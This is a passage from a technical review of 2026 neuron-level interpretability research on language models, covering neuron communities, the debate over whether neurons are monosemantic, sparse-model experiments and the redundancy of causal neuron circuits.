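In all these studies, the researchers chose the behaviour first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons instead in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts of web text, encyclopaedia articles and mathematics, and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together.

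For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. For example, if two neurons are each selected on 1% of a million prompts, chance alone would put them together about 100 times, with a typical deviation of about 10. Appearing together 300 times would give the pair a strong link. An algorithm then divided the network of links into groups, or communities.

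A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests, which use new prompts and KL divergence to measure how far the prediction changes:

- Ablating the community must change the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Ablating nearly all neurons in the tested layers must also change it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the community and ablating nearly everything else in those layers must change it by at most 0.2.

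The word "nearly" is needed because 17 neurons are important on more than a fifth of all prompts. Shilov and colleagues exclude these neurons from every community and never ablate them in the three tests.

The table gives some of the communities they found.

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | "services play an" | essential | crucial |
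| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "so that there" | are | is |
| Ending of an ordinal number | 21 | "date: 22" | nd | th |
| Copying a name from the text | 7 | "should check the" | Delta | location |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

The researchers also tested the first community on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four of the always-important neurons, but ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, gave a median of 0.05.

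The six neurons can largely replace one another. With only these six left, ablating any one of them barely changed the prediction, and the strongest one alone preserved most of the effect. Someone who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. In the copying community, by contrast, ablating one of the neurons ruined the prediction.

Communities of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3% of new prompts. The tests are lenient in one respect, because a prompt counts as explained even if a community accounts for the contribution of only one layer, with the attention heads and all other layers intact. Searching through many communities and sets of layers also produces some matches by chance. In a smaller run, communities explained 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% after neurons were shuffled among them. One community accounted for at least 12 layers in 3.3% of prompts.

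### Where small circuits fall short

The choice of ablation limits what the agreement circuits explain. Mean ablation keeps the information that sentences from one template share, including that a verb should come next. The 200 nodes therefore account for the choice between "has" and "have", but not for why the model predicts a verb at all. Arora and colleagues found that neurons still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives under zero ablation, which also removes this shared information.

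Some of the shared part comes from neurons that are important on almost every text. Arora and colleagues left 12 such neurons out of their capital circuits because they were present for every task. Three of those 12 are also among the four always-important neurons in the test of the "an" community. Leaving these neurons out makes a circuit easier to read, but the circuit then omits some of what the prediction depends on.

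Circuits also vary with the input. The 257 neurons for Dallas came from one prompt, and a question about another city has a different list. The agreement circuits avoid this problem by averaging scores over 300 sentences with the same structure, but this is possible only for tasks that fit a template. Communities are meant to capture the parts that recur in ordinary text, but most of those found so far have simple functions. A language model classified 42% as completing common phrases, 20% as suppressing particular words, and only 4% as retrieving or computing something. The method also examines only the last token, so it can't find a mechanism that begins at an earlier one.

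A faithful circuit for a complex behaviour may still be too large to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups a circuit's neurons and describes the groups automatically. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for labelling, but it still keeps 150 neurons per question about capitals after pruning.

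A list of relevant neurons can also omit the step that defines the task. Arora and colleagues asked a model for the opposites of words in nine languages. They found neurons for the language, the word's meaning and the scale it belongs to, such as temperature, but no single neuron that represented "opposite" across the prompts.

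## Does each neuron have one main job?

A circuit is much easier to understand if each neuron does one thing. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons come close to this. He and four colleagues followed with a more technical study in November, and critics replied within three weeks. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up four claims, any of which could be true without the others: only a few neurons matter at any one token, a short description can predict when a neuron is active, each neuron serves a single purpose, and together such neurons explain what the model does.

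### Two famous examples

The best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a press account of his essay, fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it. The flames are good evidence for his view because they have little in common with cats and cars except the shape. If he is right, a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V should not activate the neuron.

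Cammarata blames the earlier interpretation partly on feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The model's training data contained many cats and dogs. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* explains that the artificial images therefore tended to have whiskers and fur, whether or not the neuron was specific to animals. Cammarata's new images activate the network more like real photographs do.

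The other example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to several unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons and later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps in recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that shows what superposition predicts.

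He also has a simpler explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He thinks the layer was hard to interpret mainly because it had been hard to train. When he added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

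### Related offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds related meanings during training. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

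Under superposition, things that share a neuron can be unrelated but should rarely occur together. Recursive generalisation requires them to be related, and related things, such as "diy" and "do it yourself", often occur in the same texts.

People can find a connection between almost any two things, so a plausible chain of associations is weak evidence by itself. Leiphone describes a neuron whose responses spread from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most random directions. Observing a neuron during training is a better test. A chain from "diy" to "do it yourself", for example, would be wrong if "do it yourself" activated the neuron first. It would also be useful to ask people to invent chains between randomly paired concepts and see how often they succeed.

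These neurons could have several unrelated jobs even if superposition is the wrong explanation for them. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity has other possible causes.

### Squeezing a layer

Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model to see what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were interpretable but had broader jobs than the original neurons. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected circles.

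This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures. But superposition works best for features that are rarely present, and curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict arbitrary mixing in this layer.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried a similar experiment with much rarer features and got a very different result. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons but kept only the eight strongest activations at each token, which pushed the neurons to specialise.

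To check whether the neurons were interpretable, researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to classify 20 new texts by whether they activated the neuron, as half of them did.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse model, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Ordinary model of the same width | 0.667 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.605 |
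| Guessing | 0.500 |

They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activation of every neuron in the small layer when the sparse neuron was active. About 20 small-layer neurons accounted for 80% of the sum of these averages. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a small-layer neuron's share. For one small-layer neuron, the four most influential sparse neurons promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

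The difference between 20 and 150 mostly follows from the sizes of the layers, though Korznikov and colleagues interpret it as a sign of superposition. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons is linked to 20 neurons in the small layer, there are 163,840 links, or an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 small-layer neurons. The weights are better evidence of mixing. The weighted average of the sparse neurons' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the small-layer neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

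Sparse neurons that were often active together also tended to share more small-layer neurons. This measure can't distinguish the two explanations, because two sparse neurons active on the same tokens will have similar averages however the small layer represents them. The result would otherwise seem to favour Cammarata's explanation, since superposition should avoid combining features that occur together.

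The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. It is less clear whether ordinary training does too, because the small layer only had to copy a layer that already had thousands of specialised neurons, whereas an ordinary network can learn fewer, broader features from the start. Still, the ordinary models in the table involved no copying and scored much lower than the sparse one, which is evidence against the idea that neurons in dense language models generally have one main job. These ordinary models were very small and used ReLU neurons, so the result may not apply to large models with gated ones.

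The sparse layer's units are known in advance, so researchers can also use it to test how well learned features recover them. A transcoder's output vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 with their closest matches among the true vectors, compared with 0.465 for an SAE's. This supports Cammarata's concern that researchers who study a network through a second model may miss the network's own units.

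### Ninety per cent of poles

A neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside small related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron that promotes unrelated things when positive and when negative can therefore count as two poles with one main job each. If the poles were independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those neurons would have two jobs in all.

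The estimate can also change a lot depending on which activations count. For example, the invented neuron for tennis and law courts activates at about 8 on tennis, which makes up 1% of text, and at about 3 on law courts, which make up 5%.

| What the researcher examines | What they find | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations above 6 | Almost only tennis | 1 |
| The strongest 5% of activations | One fifth tennis, four fifths law courts | 2 |
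| The word the neuron promotes | "Court" | 1 |

Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which his tool missed because it only used the preceding text. He thinks weak activations mostly add related things. For strong activations in small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. But he regards any single score as a rough guide and thinks why things share a neuron matters more.

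The 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% that Bills and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, because they tested how well explanations predict activations. A neuron can have one main job and still fail that test if the explanation poorly predicts how strongly it activates. The two studies also used different models and tools.

### How many neurons does a token need?

The November study by Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its router selects which sub-layers, called experts, process each token, and one shared expert is always active. The main result on sparsity is that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts raises the loss by only 2.9%.

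The selected experts in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest at each token, set the other 3,776 to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

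This fits another of their findings, that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. That finding is weak evidence about how many jobs the neuron has, because a neuron that is strongly active on 1% of tokens could have one job or ten unrelated jobs that each account for 0.1% of tokens.

Inneratom-ai tested whether the result holds elsewhere by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning they don't divide their layers into experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

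| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The share is the right measure of whether a typical neuron can be ignored at a typical token, but the number matters more to someone who wants to read everything that contributed to a prediction, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read one by one.

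The fixed percentage may exaggerate the increase slightly. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 nats when the loss is 3 but 0.058 nats when the loss is 2.

Including the shared expert also changes the original result. inneratom-ai found that, with it included, the model Tigges and colleagues studied was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%. Choosing the strongest neurons from all the active experts together reduced this to 12%. That is still well below the share the largest Gemma 3 model needs, but the comparison is uneven because the router has already excluded most of the neurons in each layer.

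The router may also make individual neurons look more specialised. Suppose a neuron responds to all proper names, but its expert receives only tokens about geography. On those tokens, it looks like a neuron for place names. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from k-means clustering, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models seems to come from sorting the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

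Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used sparse probes and found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, and that the difference grows as the router selects fewer experts. Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. If the router sends a neuron only inputs about geography, the neuron does have a narrow job in the working model. But that is partly because of the router, so we can't assume that neurons in dense models are equally specialised.

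### Sorting a neuron's uses by circuit

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's jobs by tracing the circuits it takes part in, including which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. They group similar cases into what they call modes, so two passages about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both.

Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

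A rare mode can matter a lot where it occurs. Suppose a neuron has the same effect each time it is strongly active, and this happens 1,000 times for Colorado and 10 times for tornadoes. The Colorado mode then accounts for 99% of the total effect, but it doesn't help explain a prediction about a tornado.

The number of modes also depends on how the circuits are compared. Shone and Dunlap's neuron for "John" probably receives input from different neurons in a prompt about password cracking than in one about the Bible, while later layers may use its output in much the same way. The neuron would then have two modes if the comparison gave more weight to inputs, but only one if it gave more weight to outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, but that finding is only about the output.

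Tigges and colleagues also run this analysis on random directions as a baseline. A random direction combines many neurons, so if neurons are natural units, its uses should be harder to sort into a few clear modes. If random directions had equally few modes, the low counts for neurons would come from the tracing and grouping methods.

### What the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions of them. A separate model then used each description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to every western US state, the description "Colorado" still distinguishes its Colorado passages from random text.

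Cammarata's essay includes a harder test of 200 random neurons. As DeepTech describes it, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. Among the descriptions that could be evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the similar texts. If both kinds of text were equally common, predictions based on the descriptions would be right (76 + 89) / 2 = 82.5% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 95%, because the tests also differ in who wrote the texts and what counted as activation, but it suggests how much easier random text can make the task.

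The third figure measures how well a neuron's description predicts the strength of its activations. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that perfect predictions could have undone. If ablation did 100 units of damage and perfect predictions could undo only 80, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 58.

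This test is more demanding than detection because the predictions must be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use. It also provides good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model relies on. But it covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found easier to describe than weak ones.

The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that they understood what makes a neuron activate most strongly. But they could have done the same for the invented neuron by filling a text with references to tennis, without discovering that the neuron also responds to law courts.

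All of these results depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that ordinary text may be the wrong place to test the descriptions, because researchers study a model's internals partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen. The post suggests testing on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safety training. It also proposes a simple baseline test of whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

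There are reasons to expect the descriptions to fail on some such texts, although the objection doesn't show that they do. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset, and a mode as rare as the tornado one could be the main mode in some unusual kind of text. A use that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 1,000 times in 10 billion tokens, but probably not at all in a test on one million.

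### From neurons to behaviour

Even accurate descriptions of single neurons may not explain how the model gets its answer. In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The group matters, but the result doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether others could have the same effect.

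*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined these questions with groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The first experiment used questions about capital cities, with two possible answers. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

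But the neurons didn't seem to carry information about any particular capital. Replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model needed for the task in general. A comparison with random neurons can't show this, so researchers who claim that a group of neurons represents something specific should also swap in activations from other inputs.

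The second experiment used two-step questions, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question ("Who is the main character?") into the full question. In most cases the model then favored the intermediate answer. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

| Model | Questions where copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so | Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* |
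|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 neurons |

The full group was rarely necessary. In more than half of the cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, so a list of neurons that changes an answer is often only one of several that would. The "an" community that Shilov and colleagues found was similarly redundant. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect came from simple disruption.

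Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which it only slightly preferred the correct answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing the results for one of the models, so this pattern needs a test on new questions. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and redundancy may be higher or lower in the larger model.
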